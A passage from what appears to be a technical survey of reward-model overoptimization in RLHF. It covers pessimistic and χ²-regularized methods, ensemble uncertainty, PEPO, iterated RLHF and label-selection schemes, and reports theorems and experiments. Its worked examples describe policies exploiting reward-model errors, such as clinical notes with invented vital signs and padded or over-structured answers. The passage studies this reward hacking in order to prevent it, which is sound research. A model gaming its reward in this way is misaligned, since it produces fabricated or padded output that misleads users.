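The first inequality holds because low(π̂) is never above the true reward of π̂. The second holds because no policy has a higher lower bound than π̂. The remaining term, the true reward of π* minus its lower bound, is at most twice the penalty on π*. The data therefore need to cover only the comparison policy π*, a condition known as *single-policy coverage*.

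Without pessimism, the bound also includes the error on π̂, which could be any policy that the reward model overrates. A guarantee then requires *all-policy coverage*, meaning enough data about everything the optimizer might choose. In the notes example, π* always writes the tidy note with nothing invented, and nearly every comparison tests layout, so single-policy coverage is excellent. But only one comparison in n tests invention, which makes all-policy coverage very poor.

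Pessimism has regret of order Λ·√(d/n), where Λ measures how poorly the data cover π*. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for some problems every method has regret of at least that order.

Pessimistic methods are guaranteed to perform well only in comparison with policies that the data cover. If one of 100 equally likely responses is valuable and the reward model scores them all 0, a pessimistic rule is no better than any other at picking the valuable one.

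### χ² regularization

The linear formula needs fixed features, but a penalty on the coverage coefficient C works for any reward model with a known error. The change of measure shows that the true reward of a policy is at least its learned reward minus √C·ε_RM. For any β > 0, √C·ε_RM is at most C/(2β) + βε_RM²/2, so

r*(π) ≥ r̂(π) − C(π)/(2β) − βε_RM²/2.

The last term is the same for every policy. Maximizing this lower bound therefore means maximizing

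r̂(π) − (1/(2β))·(C(π) − 1),

which is the learned reward minus a penalty on the χ² divergence from π_ref. The chain of inequalities for pessimism then gives

regret ≤ √C·ε_RM + C/(2β) + βε_RM²/2,

where C is now the coefficient of π* alone. At β = √C/ε_RM the right side equals 2√C·ε_RM. This matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound that Huang and colleagues proved for every algorithm.

The optimal policy has a simple form:

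π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, β(r̂(y) − λ)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. (Huang and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) The weight on a response grows in proportion to its score, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a χ² penalty at β = 8 can make a response at most 9 times as likely as under π_ref, compared with nearly 3,000 times for a KL penalty. In the original clinical example, the χ² policy at β = 8 fabricates 8.9% of its notes, compared with 97% for the KL policy.

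A weaker KL policy could also keep the share at 8.9%, so a comparison at equal β is not quite fair. But Huang and colleagues report that on some problems no choice of β gives the KL policy the guarantee above.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' algorithm InferenceTimePessimism draws a response from approximately the χ² policy without training the model. It works as follows:

- Draw N responses from π_ref and score them with r̂.
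- Find the λ for which max(0, β(r̂(y) − λ)) averages exactly 1 over those N responses.
- Draw up to N more responses, one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/(R_max − λ), where R_max is the largest possible reward, and return the first that passes.
- If none passes, return one further draw from π_ref.

In the earlier three-response example, the good response scores 0.93, the overrated one 1 and the ordinary one 0. With the recommended β of 40, λ is 0.833. The algorithm never accepts an ordinary response, accepts a good one 58% of the time and always accepts an overrated one. But good responses are 50 times as common as overrated ones, so the first response it accepts is good 97% of the time. It needs about seven draws on average to accept a response, and its regret is about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for best-of-N with 20 candidates and about 0.50 with 1,000.

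In best-of-N, increasing N increases both computation and optimization pressure. Here β sets the pressure, and N only has to be large enough. Huang and colleagues prove that N of order βR_max, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough, and that a larger N does not weaken the guarantee. At the best β, this is roughly R_max·√C/ε_RM draws. They also show that any algorithm with the best possible regret needs at least on the order of 1/ε_RM draws.

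The GSM8K experiment described earlier also tested InferenceTimePessimism and two more reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single draw.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

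The margins of error are about 1 percentage point, so pessimism clearly outperformed best-of-N only with the weakest reward model. In that case, it prevented a loss in accuracy but produced almost no gain. The comparison also favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but left best-of-N at its full 8,192 candidates. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy at first and lowered it only when N became large, so a well-chosen N would have narrowed the gap.

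On two other benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, pessimism usually had the higher average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are graded only as right or wrong. They expect a larger difference when graders also judge the reasoning, but did not test this.

### Rewards with a distribution

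The χ² penalty uses a single number, ε_RM, for the reward model's error. The penalty could be more selective if the reward model estimated its uncertainty about each response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, assume that the reward model gives a distribution p of possible rewards for each response, and ask which single number should replace that distribution in KL-regularized training.

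Their robust answer is a form of distributionally robust optimization. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p:

minimize over Q: E over Q of r + (1/β)·KL(Q‖p).

This is the KL-regularized problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so it has the same kind of solution. The adversary reweights p by exp(−βr), and the minimum is

−(1/β)·log E over p of exp(−βr).

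The Bayesian answer treats a good outcome as an event whose probability is proportional to exp(βr) and averages over p. This gives (1/β)·log E over p of exp(βr), which raises the score of an uncertain response. It is the pessimistic formula, −(1/β)·log E over p of exp(−βr), with both signs reversed. Neither formula is the expected reward, which is what someone should use if they trust p and want the highest average reward with the usual KL penalty.

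Several common rules for combining an *ensemble* of reward models are special cases of the robust formula. The formula gives the mean score when β is near 0 and the lowest score in the ensemble when β is very large. If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², it gives exactly μ − βs²/2, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. For example, if eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the formula gives about 0.6 when β is near 0 and about −1 when β is very large.

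| Rule | β = 1 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Robust formula | 0.18 | −0.80 |
| Mean minus β/2 times the variance | 0.28 | −1.96 |
| Bayesian formula | 0.81 | 0.97 |

At β = 8 the variance rule returns a value well below the lowest score, which no distribution over the ten scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues note that the rule overshoots in this way under strong pressure, but they still recommend it for small ensembles, where the other properties of p are harder to estimate than the variance. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

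The paper sets the adversary's β equal to the training β for simplicity, but acknowledges that the training β controls how far the policy may move from π_ref, while the adversary's β controls how much to distrust the reward model.

### Pessimistic DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to penalize, but its implicit reward can be overoptimized in the same way. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO need access to the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, or to a policy close to it, and developers often have neither. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

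*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. PEPO limits the resources this takes by making each policy a small set of additional weights on the same base model. After a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on the same scale, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy assigns it.

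Suppose three policies choose between two notes, ignoring the correction. One policy gives a suspicious note 80% and a sound note 20%, while each of the others gives them 5% and 95%. The lowest probabilities are 5% for the suspicious note and 20% for the sound one. Scaled to sum to 100%, these become 20% and 80%, so PEPO returns the suspicious note 20% of the time. Averaging the three policies would return it 30% of the time.

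Adding up the lowest probabilities over all possible responses is infeasible, but PEPO can sample correctly without that sum. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, it accepts a quarter of its draws. It may need many draws when the policies favor very different responses.

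Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage when there are finitely many prompts and responses, each treated separately. They report improvements over standard DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Using more policies gives more protection but leaves less data for each, and the best number in their theory is the smallest that still guarantees pessimism.

### When the best estimate is enough

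Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that pessimism is sometimes unnecessary. Their method fits r̂ by maximum likelihood and returns the exact KL-regularized policy for that estimate, with weights exp(βr̂) and no penalty for uncertainty. They call this *greedy sampling* because it treats the estimate as correct.

The theorem measures success by the KL-regularized objective, with the true reward in place of the learned one. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward belongs to a known class of 𝒩 functions. The data must also cover the reference policy. Let K be the largest value, over all pairs of responses, of the pair's probability under π_ref divided by its probability in the data. Then greedy sampling comes within ε of the best regularized value if the number of comparisons is at least

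6β·exp(2β + 1)·K·log(𝒩/δ)/ε.

The number of samples needed to bring the regularized loss down to ε grows like 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε². A policy's regularized loss is exactly (1/β) times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. When the reward error is small, this divergence is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

The KL penalty also makes the coverage assumption strong enough. It keeps every response at most e^β times as likely as under π_ref, so data that cover π_ref also cover everything greedy sampling could return, up to a factor that depends only on β. Without the penalty, the optimizer could put all its probability on one rare, overrated response.

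This is consistent with the example with four notes, because the data there do not cover the reference policy. No comparison includes the tidy note with nothing invented, so K is infinite if π_ref ever writes that note. The KL penalty alone does not prevent the problem in that example. Suppose π_ref writes each of the four notes equally often and β = 1. The best regularized policy would include an invented vital sign in 27% of notes. If the single comparison about invention favors the note with the invented vital sign, greedy sampling includes one in 80% of notes, however many comparisons of layout there are.

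If the comparisons instead used pairs drawn from π_ref, many of them would test invention, and the fitted weight would soon become negative. Greedy sampling is therefore reasonable when the data come from the model that training starts from and optimization pressure is low.

The factor exp(2β + 1) makes the guarantee weak at higher optimization pressure, where β is larger. Leaving out K, the logarithm and ε, the requirement is about 120 comparisons at β = 1 and more than a billion at β = 8. Someone who cares about the true reward without the KL term needs a large β. Guaranteeing a true reward within about 0.05 of that of a policy with C = 4 requires a β of about 28, which raises the requirement to over 10²⁶ comparisons. These are worst-case bounds, and greedy sampling may need far fewer comparisons in practice, but they give a developer who wants to optimize hard little reason to think pessimism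 is unnecessary.

### Is the true reward in the set?

All the pessimistic guarantees above assume either that the true reward is among the possibilities considered or that ε_RM correctly measures the error, and the algorithms check neither assumption.

Wrong labels can break the assumption that the uncertainty set contains the true weight, and more data then make the error worse. Suppose annotators prefer notes with an invented vital sign 60% of the time because these notes look more thorough. Over thousands of comparisons, the fitted weight on invention approaches 0.4, and the uncertainty set shrinks around that value, leaving the true weight of −1 far outside. The pessimistic rule then chooses the tidy note with the invented vital sign, with high confidence and only a small penalty for uncertainty.

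The assumed form of the reward can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues' set requires a reward that is linear in fixed features, whereas developers normally train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues also prove an error bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. They describe existing ways of applying pessimism to neural networks as heuristics.

Ensembles cannot detect errors that all their members share. If ten reward models learned from annotators who prefer notes with invented vital signs, all ten may give such notes high scores. The variance between their scores is then close to zero, so the mean, the minimum and the robust formula give nearly the same result. Splitting the data, as PEPO does, helps with errors caused by an unlucky sample but not with errors present in every part of the data.

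The χ² method needs only ε_RM, so it can handle any kind of mistake, including mistakes caused by biased labels. But ε_RM must then measure the difference between the learned reward and the true reward, and estimating it requires trustworthy labels on responses from π_ref. In the original clinical example, a sample of 100 labeled responses has a 37% chance of containing no fabricated note. The developer would then estimate that ε_RM is zero and see no reason for caution.

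### The cost of too much caution

A larger uncertainty set protects against some of these failures but wastes information. In the example with four notes, ρ = 4/√n makes the pessimistic rule choose the plain note until n passes about 1,600, although a tidy layout is always slightly better. The published bound is far more conservative. Even if its constant C₀ were 1, a 95% guarantee would replace the 4 with about 23, and the rule would choose the plain note until n passed about 54,000. The regret during this delay is only 0.1, which is small compared with a regret of 1, but many such delays would add up.

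At its extreme, with β near zero, χ² regularization returns π_ref, which avoids every reward-model error but gains nothing from the reward model. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that using the lowest score in an ensemble can do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

The right amount of caution depends on quantities the developer usually doesn't know. The best β for the χ² penalty is √C/ε_RM, and C depends on a policy π* that nobody has found yet. If β is ten times too large or too small, the guaranteed regret is about three times as high. In experiments, researchers can try several values and keep the one that gives the most correct answers, as Huang and colleagues did on GSM8K. A developer can do the same only with reliable labels for the responses that each value of β produces.

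## Gathering new labels while optimizing

Robust and pessimistic methods work with the labels the developer already has. A developer who can still collect labels can use the early ones to choose which to collect next. In the newsletter example, a company that already knew the four groups could find the good one with four test campaigns. Optimization from samples (OPS) doesn't allow this, because the algorithm receives every sample before it makes any choice.

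### How many rounds a search needs

*The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) measures the value of follow-up queries by counting rounds. In each round, an algorithm can query the values of polynomially many sets, but it must choose them all before seeing any of that round's answers. The *adaptive complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of rounds that allows a constant-factor approximation. One round is not enough to maximize a monotone submodular function with a budget of k elements, because the OPS theorem covers every distribution, including one concentrated on the sets the algorithm would query. The greedy algorithm succeeds but needs k rounds, one for each element it adds.

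Balkanski and Singer proved that about log n rounds are enough to get arbitrarily close to a third of the maximum. Their algorithm keeps a pool of candidate elements and a partial solution. It divides the budget of k elements into m equal parts, where m is proportional to log n. In each round it draws many random sets of k/m elements from the pool and measures how much each set adds to the partial solution.

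- If they add at least OPT/(3m) on average, where OPT is the maximum, the algorithm adds the best of them to the solution.
- If they add less, it discards every element whose average contribution to a random set is below about OPT/(3k).

The algorithm can add a set at most m times before the budget runs out, and by then the solution is worth about a third of OPT. The average contributions of a set's elements add up to no more than the set's average value, so when that value is low, few elements can be above the threshold. Each round of discarding therefore shrinks the pool by a constant factor, and after about log n such rounds, everything left fits the budget. The discarded optimal elements are worth at most about OPT/3 plus the value of the final solution. This means the final solution is worth at least OPT minus OPT/3 minus its own value, so it is again worth at least a third of OPT.

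The theorem's constants are large. With a million elements, it allows about 12,600 rounds for a guarantee of 23%, so greedy needs far fewer rounds when the budget is small. Several later algorithms come within ε of greedy's 63% using on the order of log n/ε² rounds, according to *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (Li, Liu and Vondrák, 2020). Li and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds must grow polynomially as the guarantee approaches 63%.

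The number of rounds can't be reduced much below log n. Balkanski and Singer show that with log n/(12 log log n) rounds, no algorithm can guarantee even 1/log n of the maximum. Their hard functions arrange the elements in layers, each much smaller than the one outside it, with the optimal set in the middle. Every layer except the optimal set stops adding value after log² n elements. Very large sets all have the same value, so an algorithm learns nothing by querying them. A smaller set chosen without knowledge of the layers contains only about eight elements from the inner layers, too few to distinguish those layers from the optimal set. The algorithm can therefore learn only one layer per round, starting with the outermost.

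Much of the difficulty in maximization, then, comes from fixing the samples in advance. Minimization needs many more rounds. Chakrabarty, Chen and Khanna (2021), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds*, prove that minimizing a submodular function takes at least n^(1/3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or roughly 100 for a million elements. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) gives lower bounds on the number of rounds for non-smooth convex functions.

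### Comparisons from a fixed model

In *iterated RLHF*, the developer repeats the training process several times. Each time, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, people compare them, and the developer retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy again. The new labels cover responses that the last round of optimization favored, where errors in the reward model do the most harm.

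In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this can save. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and policies of the form π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)), rescaled to sum to one, with d features φ and unknown weights θ. The target is the best KL-regularized policy. Here the coverage measure C is the smallest number such that every weighted combination of features has at most C times as much variance under the target as under the policy that supplied the responses.

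Any method that learns from n comparisons of responses from π_ref provably has, on some problem, a KL divergence from the target of at least order C/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller. In these hard problems, the target gives d responses about equally often, while π_ref nearly always gives the same one. Each of the other responses appears in only about one comparison in C, so most comparisons provide little information.

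*On-policy* DPO draws each batch of responses from the current policy and needs far fewer comparisons. After a first batch of about C comparisons, the updated policy gives the rare responses more often, so a second batch of the same size is more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that the error in θ then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by ordinary sampling noise. Reducing the error to ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons offline, but only the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε) on-policy, where R is an upper bound on the size of θ. With R = 9, C = 8,100 and ε = 0.01, that is 81 million comparisons offline and 810,000 on-policy, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

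Both methods still need the first batch of about C comparisons. If π_ref almost never gives a good response, the first round has almost no good responses to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the labels in every batch follow the true reward. If the annotator is biased, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences.

A better sampling distribution can also remove the dependence on C. Kim and colleagues draw half the responses from a distribution designed in advance to test every combination of features, and then two rounds are enough. In OPS, by contrast, even the most helpful distribution fails. But their method has to solve a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for free text.

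Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat prompts. The table shows how often a judge preferred its responses to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. The original model won 32.0% of the time, and three passes of DPO over a fixed set of responses raised this to 41.3%.

| Round | On-policy DPO | REBEL | Corrected REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 43.0% | 42.2% |
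| 3 | 45.4% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | not run | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | not run | 42.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL is an existing method that fits the policy directly to differences in reward. It penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of π_ref, so the optimization pressure adds up over the rounds. REBEL's decline is consistent with this explanation, though it is less than one percentage point. The corrected version subtracts the reward that the policy already reflects. A fixed reward model labeled the responses in every round, so these results show the value of fresh responses, not of a retrained reward model.

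### Overoptimization across rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and each reward model had 70 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human annotators.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted the policy from the original model, the gold reward stayed positive in the fourth round even at high divergence. The improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

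Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the reward model then had four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the newest batch, which was no larger than the first, also prevented the collapse, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

The starting point of each round mattered too. Some runs continued from the last policy and trained the reward model on a fixed-size sample of all the comparisons. They overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered; their average gold reward was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover. Correcting the reward model with new labels doesn't necessarily undo what the policy has already learned.

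Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, including by taking the lowest score, as a pessimistic method would. With the small reward models, combining them worked no better than using the latest one. With models of 160 million parameters, it worked almost as well as pooling the data.

### Choosing which responses to label

Every round of iterated RLHF requires new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses a developer should label if the reward will be corrected only once before the final training run. They start with a cheap judge j, draw n responses from a *query distribution* ρ, obtain their true rewards, and use those rewards to turn j into a corrected reward r̂.

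Their regret bound compares the policy trained on r̂ with the one trained on r*, using the KL-regularized objective:

regret ≤ (β/2) · (coverage factor) · Var_ρ(r̂ − r*).

The variance is the *recalibration error*, the error that remains in r̂ on responses from ρ. For each t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the policy obtained by optimizing the blend (1 − t)·r̂ + t·r*. The coverage factor is the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all t and all responses y, whereas the coverage coefficient averages the ratio.

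To prove the bound, let A(t) be the logarithm of the constant that makes π_t sum to one. The regret is 1/β times the KL divergence between the two policies, and that divergence equals

∫₀¹ (1 − t)·A″(t) dt, with A″(t) = β²·Var over π_t of (r̂ − r*).

Each variance under π_t is at most the coverage factor times the variance under ρ, and the integral of 1 − t is 1/2.

In the original clinical notes example at β = 8, labeling notes from π_ref gives a coverage factor of 97. The uncorrected judge has a variance of 0.04, so the bound is about 15. If half the labeled notes are fabricated, the coverage factor drops to 2 but the variance rises to 1, so the bound only falls to 8, still well above the actual regret of 1.5. Changing the query distribution therefore helps mainly because it makes the error easy to find and correct.

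### The envelope distribution

The coverage factor depends on r*, which the developer doesn't know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that r* and r̂ both lie in some convex class of rewards around j. For each response y, let e(y) be the highest probability that optimizing any reward in the class could give y, and let Z be the sum of e(y) over all responses. The *envelope distribution* is e(y)/Z.

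This is the minimax choice, which minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. For any ρ, the worst case is the largest value of e(y)/ρ(y), which is at least the ratio's average under ρ, and that average is Z. The envelope makes the ratio equal to Z for every response, so no distribution has a smaller worst case.

Their class contains every reward whose difference from j has a standard deviation of at most M under the judge-optimized policy π_j and a total range of at most S. The envelope then depends only on π_j. In practice, one optimizes a model against the uncorrected judge, draws responses from it and rejects some of them, keeping a larger share of those to which π_j assigns low probability.

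### A thousand rare mistakes

A simplified model shows how many labels this can save. The reference policy gives a good response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one of K bad responses, all equally likely. Each bad response has a true reward of −1, but the judge scores it γ above the good one. Labeling a response corrects the score of only that response.

Take K = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and a failure probability δ of 0.05. If the labels fall on responses from π_ref, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that correction can fail with up to

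(K/2ε)·log(K/(8 log(1/δ))) ≈ 1.9 million labels.

With the envelope, 2(K + 1)·log(K/δ) labels, or about 20,000, are enough to correct every bad response with 95% probability if β is large enough. No query distribution can reliably succeed with fewer than about 1,900 labels.

"Fail" here means that at least 12 bad responses probably remain uncorrected. How much harm they do depends on the optimization pressure. The table shows the share of bad responses after training with γ = 1, calculated from the average number left uncorrected. This average is about 980 after 20,000 labels from π_ref and about 155 after 1.87 million.

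| β | 20,000 labels from π_ref | 1.87 million labels from π_ref | All bad responses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.8% | below 0.01% |
| 7 | 52% | 15% | below 0.01% |
| 10 | 96% | 77% | below 0.01% |

The failure becomes severe only under strong optimization. At β = 2, fewer than 1% of responses are bad even with 20,000 labels from π_ref. With only 12 uncorrected responses, the share of bad responses would be 1.3% at β = 7 and 21% at β = 10.

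Labels usually generalize better than this model allows. If labeling one of the 1,000 bad responses were enough to correct them all, labeling about 3,000 samples from π_ref would include one with 95% probability. About five samples from the envelope would be enough, because it produces bad responses at least half the time.

The model also makes the envelope look better by including only one good response, whereas language models have an enormous number of harmless rare responses. The envelope doesn't distinguish harmless rare responses from harmful ones, so it uses labels on both. In simulations with four bad responses that the judge overrated to different degrees, cutting the regret by 90% took up to 16 labels with one good response, 32 with five and 64 with thirteen.

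### Two tests of envelope sampling

In the clinical notes experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues also corrected the judge with eight labeled notes from the envelope. One of these notes came from an appointment where the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented vital signs, and the original judge gave it full marks.

With envelope labels, 1.0% of notes had three or more invented vital signs after 128 training updates, compared with 19.8% when the labels came from the untrained model. Quality was 0.658 versus 0.651 for the untrained model, so envelope labels prevented the damage but produced almost no gain. Each method had only three runs, and one run with the untrained model's labels produced 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8% figure.

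In the trivia experiment, labeling answers drawn from the envelope reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every answer to the 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope but more than 14,000 from the original model. With only 64 envelope labels, the model still gave the wrong answer 47% of the time under strong optimization (β = 8), compared with 90% with no labels.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested a simpler method, labeling responses from the judge-optimized model without rejecting any. This is one step of iterated RLHF. The table shows the clinical results after 64 updates.

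| Source of the eight labeled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, out of 192 | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29 | 0.589 |
| Judge-optimized model | 1 | 0.680 |
| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 |

The simpler method did at least as well here. On the trivia questions it was somewhat worse, with an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels. The method failed in the simulations where the judge overrated four bad responses by different amounts. The judge-optimized model concentrated on the most overrated response, so few labels covered the other three. Further rounds might expose them one at a time, but the simulations included only one round of correction.

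### How close the judge must be

The regret bound holds for any judge, but the argument for the envelope depends on the judge already being close to the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this. They suggest setting M near the judge's root-mean-square error on responses from π_j, but estimating that error requires true labels.

A developer can make the assumption safe by choosing a very wide class, but this weakens the guarantee. In both experiments, the limits M and S were wide enough to include every possible true reward on the scale used. The trivia task had only two possible answers, so Z could not exceed 2. For the clinical notes, however, the envelope used β = 10, S of at least 2 and a target acceptance rate of 80%. Since Z equals the acceptance rate times exp(βS), it was at least about 390 million. With a coverage factor that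 large, the bound allows any regret possible on a scale from 0 to 1 unless the recalibration error is almost exactly zero. The evidence that envelope labels helped with clinical notes therefore comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

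## Do the impossibility results apply to RLHF?

The theorem on optimization from samples (OPS) concerns set-coverage functions, not language models. Applying it to RLHF takes an argument with five premises:

1. The reward model is accurate only on average, over responses like those in its data.
2. The comparisons leave open several reward functions that agree on the data but have different best responses.
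3. The optimizer can reach the responses on which these functions disagree.
4. The developer collects all the labels before optimization starts.
5. Success means getting close to the best response that exists.

If premises 2 to 5 hold, no method is guaranteed to succeed, because the true reward function is unknown and a response that is excellent under one possible reward function may be poor under another. The impossibility doesn't depend on premise 1, since the OPS theorem also covers methods that never fit a model. But premise 1 explains why a developer might not notice the problem, because the reward model would still pass its held-out test.

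| Assumption | OPS theorem | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Label type | Exact value of each sampled set | Noisy choice between two responses |
| Function class | Set-coverage functions | Unknown; developers fit a neural network |
| Distribution | Independent draws from any one distribution | Responses from π_ref or other models |
| Benchmark | Best set within the budget | Usually π_ref, or the best policy near it |
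| Adaptivity | None | Developers can collect new labels |
| Worst or typical case | Worst function in the class | Whatever people actually prefer |

The labels make RLHF harder than OPS, while the benchmark and the chance to collect new labels make it easier. The function class could make it harder or easier, depending on how regular human preferences are.

### Average accuracy

Reward models are accurate only on average, and some are inaccurate even on average. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 of them, mostly on picking the one correct response out of four. The best model scored 84.1 out of 100 across six areas. On prompts with an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", it picked correctly 66% of the time.

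The errors also follow patterns that a policy can easily learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models used as judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. A policy can add headings and extra words to an answer on any subject, so optimization can exploit these errors on nearly every prompt. Further training on examples designed to break the patterns reduced the models' average miscalibration by only 6.9%.

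Average accuracy still predicts a reward model's performance well when optimization is light. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

### Reward functions that fit the same comparisons

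*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

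This is a small example of premise 2, since the same data led to different optima. The difference was already present in the pretrained language models. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data, the difference appeared again, and it persisted across different sources and amounts of data.

The example also shows how pretraining weakens the premise. A reward model starts from a language model that already represents much of what makes an answer sensible, so the data don't have to rule out every absurd reward function. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a bad answer, whereas choosing the wrong optimum for the hard set-coverage functions loses almost all the value. The evidence therefore shows that preference data don't settle which response is best, but not that choosing the wrong one loses much.

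Comparisons reveal less about the reward than exact values would. Suppose the true reward is linear in the 4,096 features that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model computes for each response. The exact rewards of 4,096 responses with linearly independent features would determine it. A comparison gives at most one bit, and usually less. According to a formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p) for a given difference in features, where p is the chance that the first response wins. A comparison that one response wins 99% of the time therefore gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that either response is equally likely to win.

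Faulty labels on a few prompts are especially hard to detect. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two reward functions that differ only on a share α of prompts, where the feedback is unreliable. After n labels, the KL divergence between the data that the two functions would produce is at most n·α·κ, where κ limits how much one label on such a prompt can reveal about which function is correct. With α = 0.1%, κ = 0.01 and 10,000 labels, the divergence is at most 0.1. If the two functions are equally likely to be correct, even the best statistical test would pick the wrong one at least 38% of the time.

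### RLHF and DPO with limited data

How much a dataset leaves undetermined also depends on what the developer fits to it. RLHF fits a reward model and then a policy, while DPO fits the policy directly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by the true reward of the resulting policy minus the KL penalty.

With unlimited data, RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. If only the reward model is flexible enough, RLHF finds the best policy that the policy model can represent, but DPO may not. If only the policy model is flexible enough, DPO finds the optimal policy, but RLHF may not. If neither model is flexible enough, either method can produce the better policy.

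With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which every response has two tokens and the reward is a sum of one part for each token. The first part depends on only k of d features, which makes it easier for a reward model to learn. A DPO policy generates the first token before the second, so its probability for the first token must also reflect how good the likely continuations are. The expected quality of those continuations depends on π_ref and can involve all d features, so the policy has much more to learn.

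If the part of the reward for the second token is already known, the reward model's estimation error with n comparisons is at most about √(k log d/n), ignoring constants and further logarithms, while DPO's is at least about d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these bounds are about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. The two bounds meet at about a million comparisons. A slower fitting method, which searches for the k relevant features, has an error of about k log d/n and keeps its advantage over DPO for any n.

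Shi and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. A separately trained reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. They acknowledge that the experiments were small.

This advantage is in prediction and may not carry over to optimization. The theorem is about error on the pairs in the dataset. Shi and colleagues' analysis shows that the error that matters is on pairs drawn from the policy that results from optimizing the reward, and they use the dataset's pairs as a stand-in for these. A reward model could have the smaller error on the dataset and still be wrong about the responses that optimization favors.

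### When unlimited comparisons are not enough

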